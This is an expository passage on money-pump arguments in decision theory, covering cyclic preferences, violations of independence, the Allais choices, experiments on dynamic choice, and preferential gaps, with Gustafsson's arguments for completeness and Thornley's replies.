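In every row, accepting gives the agent a unit of C where declining would give it a unit of A. It prefers C to A, so accepting is better whatever it does later. Accepting the second and third trades is better for similar reasons. If the agent accepts all three, it ends up with the units it started with and less money.

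This argument requires more of the agent's preferences than the Upfront pump does. The options must come in units that the agent can add to what it has, so the argument does not apply to a choice between three academic posts. The agent must also rank extra units in the same way however many it already holds. Dougherty admits that his pump does not work against someone whose preferences between single pints of ice cream form a cycle but whose preferences are transitive once they hold two or more pints. He finds this unsatisfying, because such preferences still seem irrational.

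The comparison within each row also assumes that the first answer does not affect the later ones. Suppose accepting the first trade would cause the agent to accept the other two, and declining it would cause the agent to decline them. The agent would then be choosing between A, B and C less the payment and A, B and C for free, so it should decline. Dougherty tries to secure this independence by assuming that the agent's choices do not change its preferences and that the agent acts only on those preferences, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's objection about damaged rationality still applies. The Deluxe pump therefore does not fully avoid the worry about trust, though the agent no longer has to predict what it will choose. Dougherty sees his argument as complementing Rabinowicz's, since together they show that an agent with intransitive preferences can lose money if either way of reasoning is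 legitimate.

John Cantwell's Three-Way Money Pump needs no prediction either. It requires a cycle in which the agent would pay a little for each preferred option, so that it prefers A− to B, B− to C, and C− to A. The agent first picks one of three branches. The first leads to a choice between A− and B, the second to a choice between B− and C, and the third to a choice between C− and A. Whichever branch it picks, the agent then takes the soured option, although it could have had the same thing for free on another branch. If it ends up with A−, for example, it could have picked the third branch and taken A.

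Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that this need not be exploitation. The agent's preferences do not determine which branch it picks, so an agent who starts with A may end up with C−, which it prefers to A. It has then paid for an improvement, and perhaps nobody has profited at its expense. Gustafsson rejects the reply that choosing C− when C was available is irrational regardless of who profits. He thinks this standard would also condemn faultless preferences in some endless series of offers, where a better result is available wherever the agent stops.

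### Rejecting backward induction

An agent who doesn't use backward induction must still choose somehow, and both myopic and naive choice permit a loss in the standard money pump. This is an objection to decision theorists who deny that backward induction is relevant to offers like these and conclude that someone who gives up an axiom of expected utility theory need not worry about being exploited.

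Arif Ahmed proposed self-regulation as an alternative in 2017. As Gustafsson describes it, a self-regulating agent avoids, if it can, any option that might lead through permitted choices to a result it would not choose from the full list. In the Upfront pump, the Uncovered-Choice Rule forbids choosing A− while A is on the list, so the agent declines the first offer and pays nothing.

Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction applies to this agent too, so declining is irrational. Ahmed answers that the agent has still avoided exploitation. Gustafsson considers this beside the point, because the question is whether cyclic preferences are compatible with rationality. If the proof is sound, the agent must either pay or choose irrationally, and neither would show that its preferences are rational. But a critic who rejects the proof's assumptions could still regard self-regulation as a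 successful defence.

Gustafsson therefore designs another pump, which makes even a self-regulating agent pay. The agent holds a gamble G that gives A, B or C with equal probability. The exploiter offers to replace it with G−, which gives a slightly worse version of whatever G would have given. If the agent declines, chance determines whether G gives A, B or C, and the exploiter then offers one swap. A double minus marks an option slightly worse than its single-minus version.

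| G gives | G− gives | Swap on offer if the agent keeps G |
|---|---|---|
| A | A− | C−− |
| B | B− | A−− |
| C | C− | B−− |

If the sourings are small enough, the agent prefers the swap in every row, so it would accept whichever one it faced. Keeping G therefore amounts to an equal chance of A−−, B−− and C−−. The agent prefers G−, which gives the same chances of slightly better versions. It prefers G to both of these prospects, so it would choose neither from the full list, but it can't avoid ending up with one of them. Self-regulation therefore forbids neither, and the agent takes G− although it could have kept G for free. This pump is also BI-terminating.

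### Predicting a choice while making it

The philosopher Isaac Levi raised a different doubt, holding that deliberation crowds out prediction, so an agent cannot assign probabilities to the options it is still choosing between. One argument for this view concerns bets. Suppose the drinker is deciding whether to accept A−, and someone offers them a bet that pays $10 if they do. The drinker can win by accepting, so what they would pay for the bet depends on how much they mind accepting, not on how likely they think it is. If a person's probabilities are just the odds at which they would bet, the drinker has no probability for accepting.

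Rabinowicz has argued against Levi that deliberating about a choice need not rule out predicting it. The example may show only that bets are a poor measure of belief when the bettor controls the result. In any case, the proof for the Upfront pump does not require the agent to predict its current choice, since at the first and second offers it predicts only its answer to the next one. Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, reach a similar condition for games within Aumann's framework. Each player must know that the players are rational at later nodes, but need not know this about earlier ones.

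Levi's view is more troublesome for the claim that the agent could have kept A, which would require declining all three offers. On his view, an agent that is now deliberating about that whole plan cannot also predict that it would accept B. If it does predict this, declining B is not among its present options, and neither is keeping A. Gustafsson's definition of an available plan allows an agent to predict that it will not follow a plan it could intentionally follow. A follower of Levi would reject this, and so could accept every step of the backward reasoning while denying that the agent paid for something it could have kept for free.

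## Risky options and violations of independence

An agent with acyclic preferences may still pay for what it could have kept for free if its preferences between gambles violate independence. This axiom makes planning and backward induction agree at chance nodes. Preferences that violate it are common, and several decision theorists defend them as rational.

### The axiom and the common-ratio choices

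Let XpZ be a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. Independence requires an agent who prefers X to Y also to prefer XpZ to YpZ, for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1. The two gambles differ only in whether they give X or Y with probability p, and the agent prefers X.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported a well-known violation of independence in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They gave 95 people two hypothetical choices with payoffs in Israeli pounds, which later writers usually change to dollars.

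| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option | Chose safer | Chose riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3,000 for sure | 80% chance of $4,000 | 80% | 20% |
| Second | 25% chance of $3,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 | 35% | 65% |

Dividing both chances of winning in the first pair by four gives the second pair, so economists call the pattern the common-ratio effect. Let A be $3,000 for sure, B an 80% chance of $4,000, and C nothing. With p = 0.25, the second choice is between ApC and BpC. Someone who makes the majority choice both times prefers A to B, but BpC to ApC.

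No utility function fits these choices. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first choice requires u($3,000) to be greater than 0.8 · u($4,000). The second requires 0.2 · u($4,000) to be greater than 0.25 · u($3,000), and multiplying both sides by four contradicts the first requirement.

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory that permits such choices. Her agents have a utility function and also a risk function r, which determines how much weight they give to the chance of doing better than the worst result. If a gamble guarantees utility m and adds x with probability p, its value is m + r(p) · x. An agent for whom r(p) = p maximizes expected utility. Consider instead a cautious agent with r(p) = (p + p²)/2, whose utilities are dollar amounts:

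| Prospect | Weight on winning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A: $3,000 for sure | 1 | $3,000 |
| B: 80% chance of $4,000 | 0.72 | $2,880 |
| ApC: 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.15625 | $468.75 |
| BpC: 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.12 | $480 |

This agent can rank every prospect, and its ranking is transitive. It makes the majority's choice in both cases.

### Two meanings of "stable"

Now suppose there is first a 75% chance that the agent gets nothing and the game ends. Otherwise, it chooses between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000.

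At the start, the plan to take the $3,000 offers a 25% chance of $3,000, and the plan to gamble offers a 20% chance of $4,000. The cautious agent prefers the plan to gamble, but if it reaches the choice, it takes the $3,000.

The agent's preferences between prospects stay the same throughout, unlike those of the renter who switched flats, whose ranking changed over time. At the start the agent already preferred $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, and at the later choice it still prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The same two branches lead to different prospects once the 75% risk has passed.

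"Stable preferences" can mean two things. An agent's ranking may stay the same at every node, which is constancy. Or its later choices may agree with the plan it liked best at the start, which economists call dynamic consistency. In a survey of alternatives to expected utility theory, Starmer (2000) describes an agent without dynamic consistency, who picks the best path at the first node and is then unwilling to follow it. He reports that the economist Peter Wakker compares such an agent to someone with a split personality. The comparison is misleading here if it suggests two sets of preferences.

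The money-pump argument needs only constancy. Assuming agreement as well would beg the question, because people who reject independence already reject what agreement requires in this tree. For an agent with a fixed ranking who considers only the options it can still reach, agreement here means that if the agent prefers A to B, it does not prefer BpC to ApC.

An agent could also keep to its plan by letting its later choice depend on the risk it has already run, as the economist Mark Machina proposes. It would then gamble at the later node, but it would violate separability.

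### The independence pump

Gustafsson turns the pattern into a money pump. Suppose the cautious agent owns a ticket for BpC, which gives it a 25% chance of getting B and otherwise nothing. B is an 80% chance of $4,000. The exploiter immediately offers to let the agent keep its ticket and hear no more offers if it pays $5. If the agent declines and then gets B, the exploiter will offer to swap B for $3,000.

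| Offer | Accepting leads to | Declining leads to | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later: $3,000 for B | $3,000 (value $3,000) | 80% chance of $4,000 (value $2,880) | Accept |
| First: pay $5 to end the offers | 20% chance of $4,000, less $5 (value $475) | 25% chance of $3,000 (value $468.75) | Accept |

The agent pays $5 for the ticket it already had, and would have paid up to $11.25. If it had declined both offers, it would have kept the ticket and been $5 better off however chance turned out.

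The agent pays $5 to remove the option of taking the $3,000. It could decline the $3,000 if the option remained, but it knows that it would accept, and by its current preferences that would spoil a better gamble.

As in the Upfront pump, only an agent who looks ahead pays. A myopic agent sees a choice between a ticket and the same ticket for $5, so it declines to pay. A naive agent also declines, because it plans to keep the ticket to the end. If either agent gets B, it swaps B for $3,000. Each has then exchanged its ticket for a prospect it liked less at the start, but neither has bought back what it already owned.

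The prediction also depends on constancy and expected constancy. If the agent thought that good luck in the first stage would make it bolder, it might expect to keep B, and it would then have no reason to pay.

### How the assumptions compare with those for cycles

The independence pump and the Upfront pump rest on nearly the same assumptions. Both are BI-terminating, so the agent only needs to trust its rationality at nodes it can reach without choosing irrationally. Both use separability, the Principle of Unexploitability and the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability. Both also assume that a small enough payment doesn't reverse the agent's preferences. Gustafsson needs one further assumption, a limited form of transitivity, when he extends the argument against cyclic preferences to cycles in which indifference replaces some of the preferences.

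However, the shared assumption of separability seems less secure in the risky case than in a cycle of sure prospects. In the cycle, an agent who violates separability refuses a trade because of something it gave up earlier, which looks like worrying about a sunk cost. In the risky case, the agent would take a gamble because it had accepted that gamble as part of a larger one, which seems easier to defend. Most defenders of common-ratio preferences who want to keep to their plans answer the argument by rejecting separability.

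Chance also complicates Unexploitability. The agent must end up with something worse than it could have had, but if the argument compared only probabilities, the agent could pay and still get lucky. Gustafsson therefore makes the prizes depend on the same chance event whether or not the agent pays, so that paying leaves the agent $5 worse off however the event turns out.

Finally, the calculation treats a 25% chance of an 80% chance of $4,000 as a 20% chance of $4,000. This assumption, the reduction of compound lotteries, is part of treating prospects as probability distributions over final outcomes. It played no role in the Upfront pump, which has no chance nodes. Starmer lists a theory by Uzi Segal among those that reject this assumption. An agent who cares how many stages a gamble has may not have the preferences that the exploiter relies on.

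The conclusion is also weaker than the axiom. The pump works against an agent who prefers A to B and BpC to ApC, but independence also forbids preferring A to B while being indifferent between ApC and BpC. Gustafsson reduces this second case to the first:

- The agent prefers A to B by some margin, so it also prefers a slightly soured A− to B.
- It prefers ApC to A−pC, since these are the same gamble except that one prize is worse.
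- It is indifferent between BpC and ApC, so by transitivity it prefers BpC to A−pC.

The agent now prefers A− to B, and BpC to A−pC, so the pump works with A− in place of A. A third possibility is that the agent has a preferential gap between ApC and BpC. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming completeness, which he defends with a separate money pump. The full case for independence therefore depends on the cases for completeness and transitivity, but the case against reversals does not.

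### A pump for the Allais choices

The most famous objection to independence is an example that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. It has four lotteries:

| Lottery | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| L₂ | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| L₃ | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| L₄ | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people prefer L₁ to L₂ and L₄ to L₃. The first pair becomes the second if we replace an 89% chance of $1 million with an 89% chance of nothing in both lotteries. Independence implies that this shared part should not matter.

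The previous pump doesn't automatically work here because it requires a preference between the parts that differ, $1 million for sure and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The two Allais preferences do not include such a preference. Gustafsson addresses this problem with a coin toss.

Suppose the agent has a ticket that gives L₃ if a fair coin lands heads and L₂ if it lands tails. The exploiter offers to go away for $1. If the agent declines, the exploiter waits for the coin to land, then offers to swap L₃ for L₄ if it landed heads, or L₂ for L₁ if it landed tails. Either swap costs $2, and the agent would accept whichever one was offered.

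If the agent declined the first offer, it would therefore get L₄ on heads and L₁ on tails, less $2. Before the $2 is subtracted, this is a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, the same as the original ticket. The agent is choosing between these chances less $1 and the same chances less $2, so it pays the $1, although it could have kept its ticket for free.

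This pump relies on the dominance principle that if two gambles give the same chances of the same prizes, but one costs more whatever happens, the agent prefers the cheaper one. An agent who likes certainty has no reason to reject this. Gustafsson points out that Buchak herself accepts a stronger dominance principle, so she can't object to this step. To resist the argument, she would have to reject separability, backward induction, or the inference from exploitation to irrationality.

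### Paying to avoid free information

The same preferences can make an agent pay to stay ignorant. Suppose the cautious agent must choose between two tickets, both worthless unless an event with a 25% probability happens. If it happens, the first ticket pays $3,000, and the second gives an 80% chance of $4,000. Before learning whether the event happens, the agent chooses the second ticket, which it values at $480.

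Someone offers to tell the agent, for free, whether the event has happened before the agent chooses. If the event has not happened, the choice makes no difference. If it has, the agent will take the first ticket, because it prefers $3,000 for sure. Accepting the offer therefore gives the agent a 25% chance of $3,000, which it values at only $468.75. The agent would pay up to $11.25 to avoid being told.

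An expected-utility maximizer never needs to do this. It could always ignore the news and choose as it would have without it, and backward induction finds a plan at least as good. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of such an agent's best choice. The cautious agent could also ignore the news, but it knows that it would act on the news after learning it.

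Buchak accepts that some agents can rationally decline free evidence. People sometimes avoid information for good reasons, for instance because it would frighten them or spoil a surprise. But the cautious agent avoids the news only because of what it would then choose, based on a ranking that it already has and does not regard as mistaken. The bettor in Elga and Gustafsson's two-urn example is in a similar position, since it pays before it can learn whether the balls match.

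### Giving up independence or a complete ordering

Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*, compares two ways of relaxing expected utility theory. The first keeps a complete ranking of options but gives up independence, which he notes is the usual way to accommodate the Allais choices. The second keeps independence but lets the agent leave some options unranked. Seidenfeld argues for the second because he thinks the first makes an agent's choices incoherent when it faces a series of them.

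His test is that replacing an option at a later choice with one the agent ranks as equally good should not affect which plans are acceptable at the start. The cautious agent fails this test. Suppose it can take $475 now or accept a 25% chance of reaching a later choice between B and $2,000. It would choose B there, so it values the chance at $480 and turns down the $475.

The agent is indifferent between B and $2,880 for sure, and it would prefer either to $2,000. But if $2,880 replaces B, a 25% chance of it is worth only 0.15625 · 2,880 = $450, so the agent now takes the $475. The substitution reverses the agent's first choice even though it makes no difference to the agent at the later one.

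An agent that satisfies independence but has incomplete preferences can pass the test. Suppose it uses a range of probability distributions and counts two options as equal only if they have the same expected utility under every one of them. Replacing one option with the other then leaves the whole plan's expected utility unchanged under each distribution. The agent will also lack a preference between many options that are not equal in this sense, but it doesn't have to treat those as interchangeable to pass the test.

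Edward McClennen objected that the test begs the question. Anyone who rejects independence already denies that equally good parts of a gamble can always replace each other, so the cautious agent's failure is to be expected. Seidenfeld replied with a proof that the test follows from backward induction if one fixed ordering of plans underlies all the agent's choices. In 1997, Rabinowicz argued that this proof is either invalid or relies on an unacceptable assumption. The cautious agent supports his doubt, because it reasons backward and has a fixed ranking of prospects but still fails the test, so the proof must need more than a fixed ranking.

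In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), Rabinowicz had already defended people who violate independence. He suggested that a sensible agent might combine backward reasoning with keeping to a plan. How much this helps depends on whether an agent can rationally keep to a plan when they would otherwise choose differently.

Buchak's defence is that a person may reasonably care about how good and bad results are spread across a whole gamble, and not only about each possible result weighted by its probability. On this view, the cautious agent fails Seidenfeld's test because B and $2,880, though equally good alone, contribute differently to the spread of results in a larger gamble. This makes the agent's preferences intelligible, but the agent still loses $5, which makes every result worse and leaves the spread unchanged.

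Seidenfeld's alternative also has drawbacks. Huntley observes that a solution to a whole tree may deserve suspicion if it disagrees with the solution to a later part considered on its own, though some authors consider such disagreement perfectly rational. He and Troffaes prove that an agent who gives up either a complete ranking or independence will face such disagreement in some trees. Gustafsson constructs money pumps against agents with incomplete preferences, though these need further assumptions about how an agent chooses when it prefers neither option.

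Either way of relaxing the theory may still fall short as a description of how people choose. In *Ever since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2021) tested all the axioms together on the same subjects. For most subjects, departures from independence were statistically significant but minor compared with departures from a consistent ordering, from preferring more to less, or from both.

### Experiments on choosing before and after chance moves

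The common-ratio effect shows that people treat two pairs of gambles differently. It doesn't show where in a tree the difference arises, since we can get from the first pair to the second in several small steps. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested the steps separately, with real money. Their design compares five forms of the problem:

| Form of the problem | Principle that equates it with the next form |
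|---|---|
| Choose between a sure amount and a gamble | Separability |
| Chance moves first, then make the same choice | Timing independence |
| Commit to the same choice before chance moves | Frame independence |
| Choose between the matching two-stage gambles | Reduction of compound lotteries |
| Choose between the matching one-stage gambles | |

If people obeyed all four principles, they would make the same choice in the first and last forms, and there would be no common-ratio effect. Earlier experiments with real incentives had to assume some principle of this kind to interpret their results, but this design does not.

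Cubitt and colleagues found that people chose differently depending on whether they decided before or after a chance event, which violates timing independence. Starmer later called the result surprising because nearly every theory of choice over time assumes timing independence. The one exception he knows of is a model by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, in which an agent plans around what its later self will do. The cautious agent behaves this way. It would commit to the gamble in advance, but takes the $3,000 if it chooses later.

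Kahneman and Tversky's own results, however, suggest that committing early does not always make people view the whole tree as one gamble. They described the two-stage game to 141 people and told them to choose before the first stage. Of these, 78% chose the sure $3,000, as if the first stage did not exist. Those choices were hypothetical, though, and the description drew attention to the second stage.

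In *Are Bygones Bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) examined separability more closely. Each of their 377 subjects faced one real task, based on a choice between £8 for sure and an 80% chance of £14. Some subjects chose straight away. Others first had to get through either one risk or six, with a 25% overall chance of doing so in both cases.

| Risks before the choice | People who reached it | Chose the gamble |
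|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 56% |
| One | 50 | 48% |
| Six | 46 | 52% |

The differences are not statistically significant. On Machina's view, people with common-ratio preferences should have gambled more often after surviving a risk, but slightly fewer gambled. Of the 144 people who made the choice, only four mentioned the past when explaining their decision.

With about fifty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of past risks on real choices. But it would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in the same subjects' answers to hypothetical common-ratio questions. In one of these questions, 54% chose a 75% chance of £30 over £18 for sure, and 88% chose the riskier option when both probabilities were a fifth as large.

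The common-ratio effect may only partly reflect people's preferences. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* discusses the possibility that random mistakes inflate it. When both probabilities are small, the two gambles differ little in expected utility, so people are more likely to pick the one they like less by mistake. The effect also depends on the choice of prizes and probabilities. A later experiment, *When Allais meets Ulysses*, gave the same people several multistage problems and found that the level of the probabilities plays an important part in whether their choices match their plans.

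None of this shows whether people foresee their own reversals, as the money pump requires. Hey and Paradiso (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, come closer to testing this by asking what people would pay to face each form of a problem. Forty students bid in auctions for three sets of problems. The table gives their average bids.

| Available gambles | Choose after chance moves | Commit before chance moves | Choose between the gambles directly |
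|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of £4, or 24% chance of £12 | £4.51 | £2.42 | £3.92 |
| 60% chance of £4, or 48% chance of £7 | £3.30 | £1.93 | £3.24 |
| 30% chance of £4, or 6% chance of £40 | £7.77 | £4.06 | £6.99 |

An expected-utility maximizer would bid the same for all three forms. An agent like the cautious one would never bid less for committing than for choosing later, since it pays for commitment in the pump. But the students consistently bid least for committing.

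These bids are a rough measure of what the problems were worth to the students. A 6% chance of £40 is worth £2.40 on average, yet students bid more than three times as much for the right to choose between it and a smaller prize. Commitment nevertheless has the same place in the order of bids in all three sets. Hey and Paradiso suggest that people may like to put decisions off, or that they may avoid committing themselves because they don't know what they will prefer later. In the second case, they lack the self-knowledge that the pump requires.

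## Preferential gaps, where preferences do not settle the choice

In most of the money pumps discussed so far, the agent strictly prefers one branch to the other at every choice it has to predict. An agent with a preferential gap may lack such a preference. It may then be unable to predict what it will choose, even if it knows all its preferences and correctly expects to keep them.

### An apple and an orange

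Someone choosing between an apple and an orange may prefer neither, yet not regard them as equally good, because they are good in different ways. A single choice cannot distinguish this preferential gap from indifference, since in both cases the person might take either fruit. Gustafsson points out that if we replaced all of an expected-utility maximizer's indifference with gaps, it would be no easier to exploit. An argument for completeness therefore needs some practical difference between gaps and indifference.

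Indifference between two options becomes a preference whenever either one gets even slightly better or worse, but a preferential gap persists through some of these changes. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, compares two cases. An agent who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer one of them if someone adds a dollar to it. But a person with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar.

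Let A be the apple, B the orange, and A− the apple minus one cent. The agent prefers A to A−. If it were indifferent between A and B, it would also prefer B to A−. If it instead has a preferential gap between them, it may have no preference between B and A− either.

Gaps can also arise between more ordinary options and gambles. In an example from Robert Aumann, an agent prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if the lottery is very likely to give coffee, and prefers the lottery if it is very likely to give tea. In between, there may be a range of probabilities where the agent prefers neither, instead of an exact probability at which its preference switches.

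Gustafsson treats insensitivity to some souring (a slight worsening of one option) as part of what "gap" means. He also makes the substantive assumption that if a gap persists when one option is soured, it persists under some souring of the other, because whatever makes the options hard to compare should work in both directions. A possible exception is a gap between existing and never existing, since it is unclear how anything could make never existing slightly worse. Gustafsson excludes such cases by considering only prospects whose outcomes the agent could face in some decision.

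### A choice that the agent cannot predict

Suppose the agent can keep A or move on to a choice between A− and B. It prefers A to A−, and it has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two options. Ruth Chang suggested this problem in 1997, and it is now known as the single-souring money pump.

To reason backward, the agent must first predict whether it would take A− or B. The stability assumption lets an agent predict a later choice from its present preferences, but this agent has no preference between A− and B. Even though it knows this, expects it to remain true, and trusts itself to choose rationally, it can't predict which option it would take, because either choice would be rational.

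The agent's preferences therefore don't settle the first choice either. If it moves on, it might get B, which it does not like less than A. But it might instead take A−, which it does not like less than B, and it would then have paid a cent for an apple it could have kept for free.

Huntley and Troffaes pass back every acceptable option, which gives a sensible list of plans. The agent passes back both A− and B, compares them with A, and drops A−. It can then plan either to keep A or to move on and take B. But it also needs to know whether it would carry out the second plan, and its preferences do not guarantee that it would.

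The agent could instead assign probabilities to its own later choice. Many theorists represent an agent with gaps by a set of utility functions, and say that it prefers one option to another only if all the functions agree. Suppose the agent has two:

| Option | First utility function | Second utility function |
|---|---|---|
| A: the apple | 10 | 6 |
| A−: the apple less one cent | 9 | 5 |
| B: the orange | 6 | 10 |
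| Equal chances of A− and B | 7.5 | 7.5 |

If the agent thinks it is equally likely to take A− or B, moving on has an expected utility of 7.5 on both functions. That is less than the utility of A on the first function and more on the second, so the agent still has a preferential gap between A and moving on at the first choice.

The calculation also relies on a disputed view of how agents with gaps should rank gambles. Suppose an agent values an apple at 3 and an orange at 1 on one function, and the reverse on the other. One trade gives it three apples for two oranges, which is worth 7 on the first function and −3 on the second. Another gives it three oranges for two apples, which is worth −3 and 7. The agent prefers neither trade to doing nothing. But a coin toss between the trades is worth 2 on both functions, so the agent prefers it to doing nothing. This violates Negative Dominance, the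 principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this principle conflicts with independence if an agent's preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options. This challenges Seidenfeld's proposal to keep independence and give up a complete ordering.

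Francis and Gustafsson (2025) discuss a related conflict in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Suppose one gamble gives the apple on heads and the orange on tails, while a second gives the orange plus a cent on heads and the apple plus a cent on tails. The second offers the same chances of slightly better prizes, which seems a good reason to prefer it. Yet however the coin lands, the agent does not prefer the second gamble's prize to the first's. Francis and Gustafsson argue that the agent should prefer the second gamble.

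### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

A money pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. It is non-forcing if going along is never irrational but is not required at some step. The Upfront pump is forcing because refusing the first offer would be irrational for an agent with cyclic preferences. The single-souring pump is non-forcing because the agent can keep A, or move on and take B, without acting against any preference.

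A non-forcing pump is an unreliable way to make money. Gustafsson notes that the exploiter might only swap an orange for an apple, which need not be in the exploiter's interest. The pump is also a weaker argument, because under the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, preferences are irrational if they *force* an agent to violate a requirement of rationality, and the agent's gap does not force it to take A−.

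A variant from the economist Peter Hammond makes the loss harder to avoid. The agent first picks between two branches, one leading to a choice between A− and B, the other to a choice between A and B−. On either branch, the agent may take a soured option whose unsoured version was available on the other. But it may also take B on the first branch or A on the second, so this pump is non-forcing as well.

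### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson first argues that the agent in the single-souring problem must keep A. He relies on the Principle of Rational Decomposition: if an agent whose beliefs and preferences are not irrational makes an irrational sequence of choices, at least one of those choices is irrational. Otherwise the agent could violate a requirement of rationality over some period without doing anything irrational at any moment in it. Such a requirement could not guide the agent, which can only make its current choice.

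The argument then runs as follows:

1. Moving on and then taking A− is an irrational sequence, because the agent could have had A.
2. If the agent's beliefs and preferences are not irrational, one of the two choices must be.
3. It cannot be the choice of A−. By Decision-Tree Separability, only A− and B matter once A is gone, and the agent does not prefer B.
4. So if the agent goes on to take A−, moving on was irrational.
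5. Whether a choice is rational now may depend on what the agent expects to do later, but not on what it will in fact do. So moving on is irrational even if the agent would take B.

Under the resulting precaution principle, an agent that knows what choices it will face should not give up X for a later choice between X− and Y unless it prefers Y to X−.

Rabinowicz offers a counterexample to Rational Decomposition in which an agent is undecided between two rankings, one that puts B above A above A−, and another that puts A above A− above B. Moving on looks acceptable by the first ranking, and taking A− looks acceptable by the second, but the sequence of both choices is unacceptable by either ranking, since each puts A above A−. Gustafsson replies that this agent judges its first choice myopically. Rabinowicz suggests adding that the agent mistakenly expects to take B. Gustafsson answers that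 even then, no requirement on the whole sequence would steer the agent away from A− at any particular moment.

Hedden, who judges a series of decisions only by the individual decisions in it, could accept Rational Decomposition and draw the opposite conclusion, that the sequence ending in A− is not irrational.

Gustafsson rejects the objection that the agent's mistake is choosing A−. On this objection, an agent that assumes it was rational to move on must take B, since taking A− would make moving on a mistake. Gustafsson replies that the agent can no longer get A by then, and it gains nothing by making its earlier choice look rational. He adds that an agent who ends up with A− should regret giving up A, but has no reason to regret turning down B, which it did not prefer to A−.

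The precaution principle protects the agent from the single-souring pump, but Gustafsson uses the same principle to build a forcing pump. The agent holds A, and the exploiter plans four offers but will leave as soon as the agent accepts one. A−− is slightly worse than A−, and the sourings are small enough that the agent has a preferential gap between any version of A and any version of B that it must compare.

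| Offer | Accepting leads to | Declining leads to | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: B− for A | B− | A | Either |
| 3: B for A | B | A or B− | Accept, by precaution |
| 2: A−− for A | A−− | B | Either |
| 1: A− for A | A− | A−− or B | Accept, by precaution |

At offer 3, the agent can have B for certain. Declining might lead to B−, and the agent does not prefer A to B−, so the principle requires it to accept. At offer 1, it can have A− for certain. Declining might lead to A−−, and the agent does not prefer B to A−−, so it must accept that offer too. It pays for an apple that it could have kept by declining all four offers.

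This pump is not BI-terminating, because the agent may decline offer 2 and reach offer 3, but Gustafsson's proof uses only the weak assumptions about trust that he used for the Upfront pump. Suppose the agent could reach offer 4 without choosing irrationally. It might take B− there, so declining offer 3 would have been irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose it could reach offer 3 without choosing irrationally. It would accept B there, so at offer 2 it might choose either way, and declining offer 1 would have been irrational. The remaining case is that it could reach offer 2 but not offer 3 without choosing irrationally. Declining offer 2 would then be irrational, so it would take A−−. It prefers A− to A−−, so declining offer 1 would again have been irrational.

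### The premise that carries the weight

Without the precaution principle, the agent's preferences do not require it to accept offer 1, so the pump is no longer forcing. The principle is hard to accept if the agent fully controls the later choice. An agent worried about ending up with A−− can decline it when the time comes. Paying now to avoid that choice seems unnecessary, especially since the agent can decline every offer without acting against a preference.

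Gustafsson applies the principle even to an agent who is certain of how it will choose, because his derivation has no premise about what the agent expects to choose. For example, an agent that always breaks ties in favour of the orange can be sure that moving on in the single-souring problem will lead to B. The principle applies to this agent too, although the agent seems to need no precaution.

Gustafsson allows that one objection would block the derivation. If an agent is certain that it will follow a tie-breaking rule, perhaps it would be irrational not to follow it. Taking A− would then be the irrational choice, and moving on could be rational. He says that this contradicts separability. The derivation therefore depends on separability more than on any of his other premises, because separability is what makes moving on the irrational choice instead of taking A−.

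Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes completeness, since otherwise an agent could prefer A to B and B to C but have a preferential gap between A and C. The Upfront pump works without this assumption because an agent with cyclic preferences has a strict preference at every step.

Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to arrive at a ranking if one compares the options. On this account, completeness does not require an agent to have already formed an opinion about every possible pair of options, which nobody has done. Similarly, a pocket calculator does not store the sum of every pair of numbers, but it can work out any sum when someone enters the numbers. The account makes completeness easier to satisfy but self-knowledge harder, because an agent may have a preference that it has not yet worked out. Until the agent works it out, it cannot use that preference to predict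 a later choice.

### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley argues that agents with gaps can avoid such losses without completing their preferences. He proposes that they never choose an option they like less than one they have already turned down. In the single-souring problem, an agent that moves on has turned down A. It likes A− less than A, so the policy rules out A− and the agent takes B. An agent with this policy can predict that choice in advance, and it may either keep A or move on.

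Thornley argues that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided the agent knows the offers in advance, reasons backward and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy forbids Y because the agent prefers X to Y. Taking Z would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer X to Z, and an agent that reasons backward would not have given up X for a choice between two worse options.

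However, the policy as literally stated does not protect the agent at the first offer of Gustafsson's four-offer pump. The agent has not yet turned anything down, so the policy allows it to accept A−, even though it could keep A by declining every offer.

Thornley proposed a broader rule in response to *Why Not Subagents*, a post by John Wentworth and David Lorell. He called it the Caprice Rule, after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson for agents with several probability functions. It forbids a series of trades ending in X if another available series ends in Y, where Y is no worse than X on any of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. The agent may choose arbitrarily among the remaining series.

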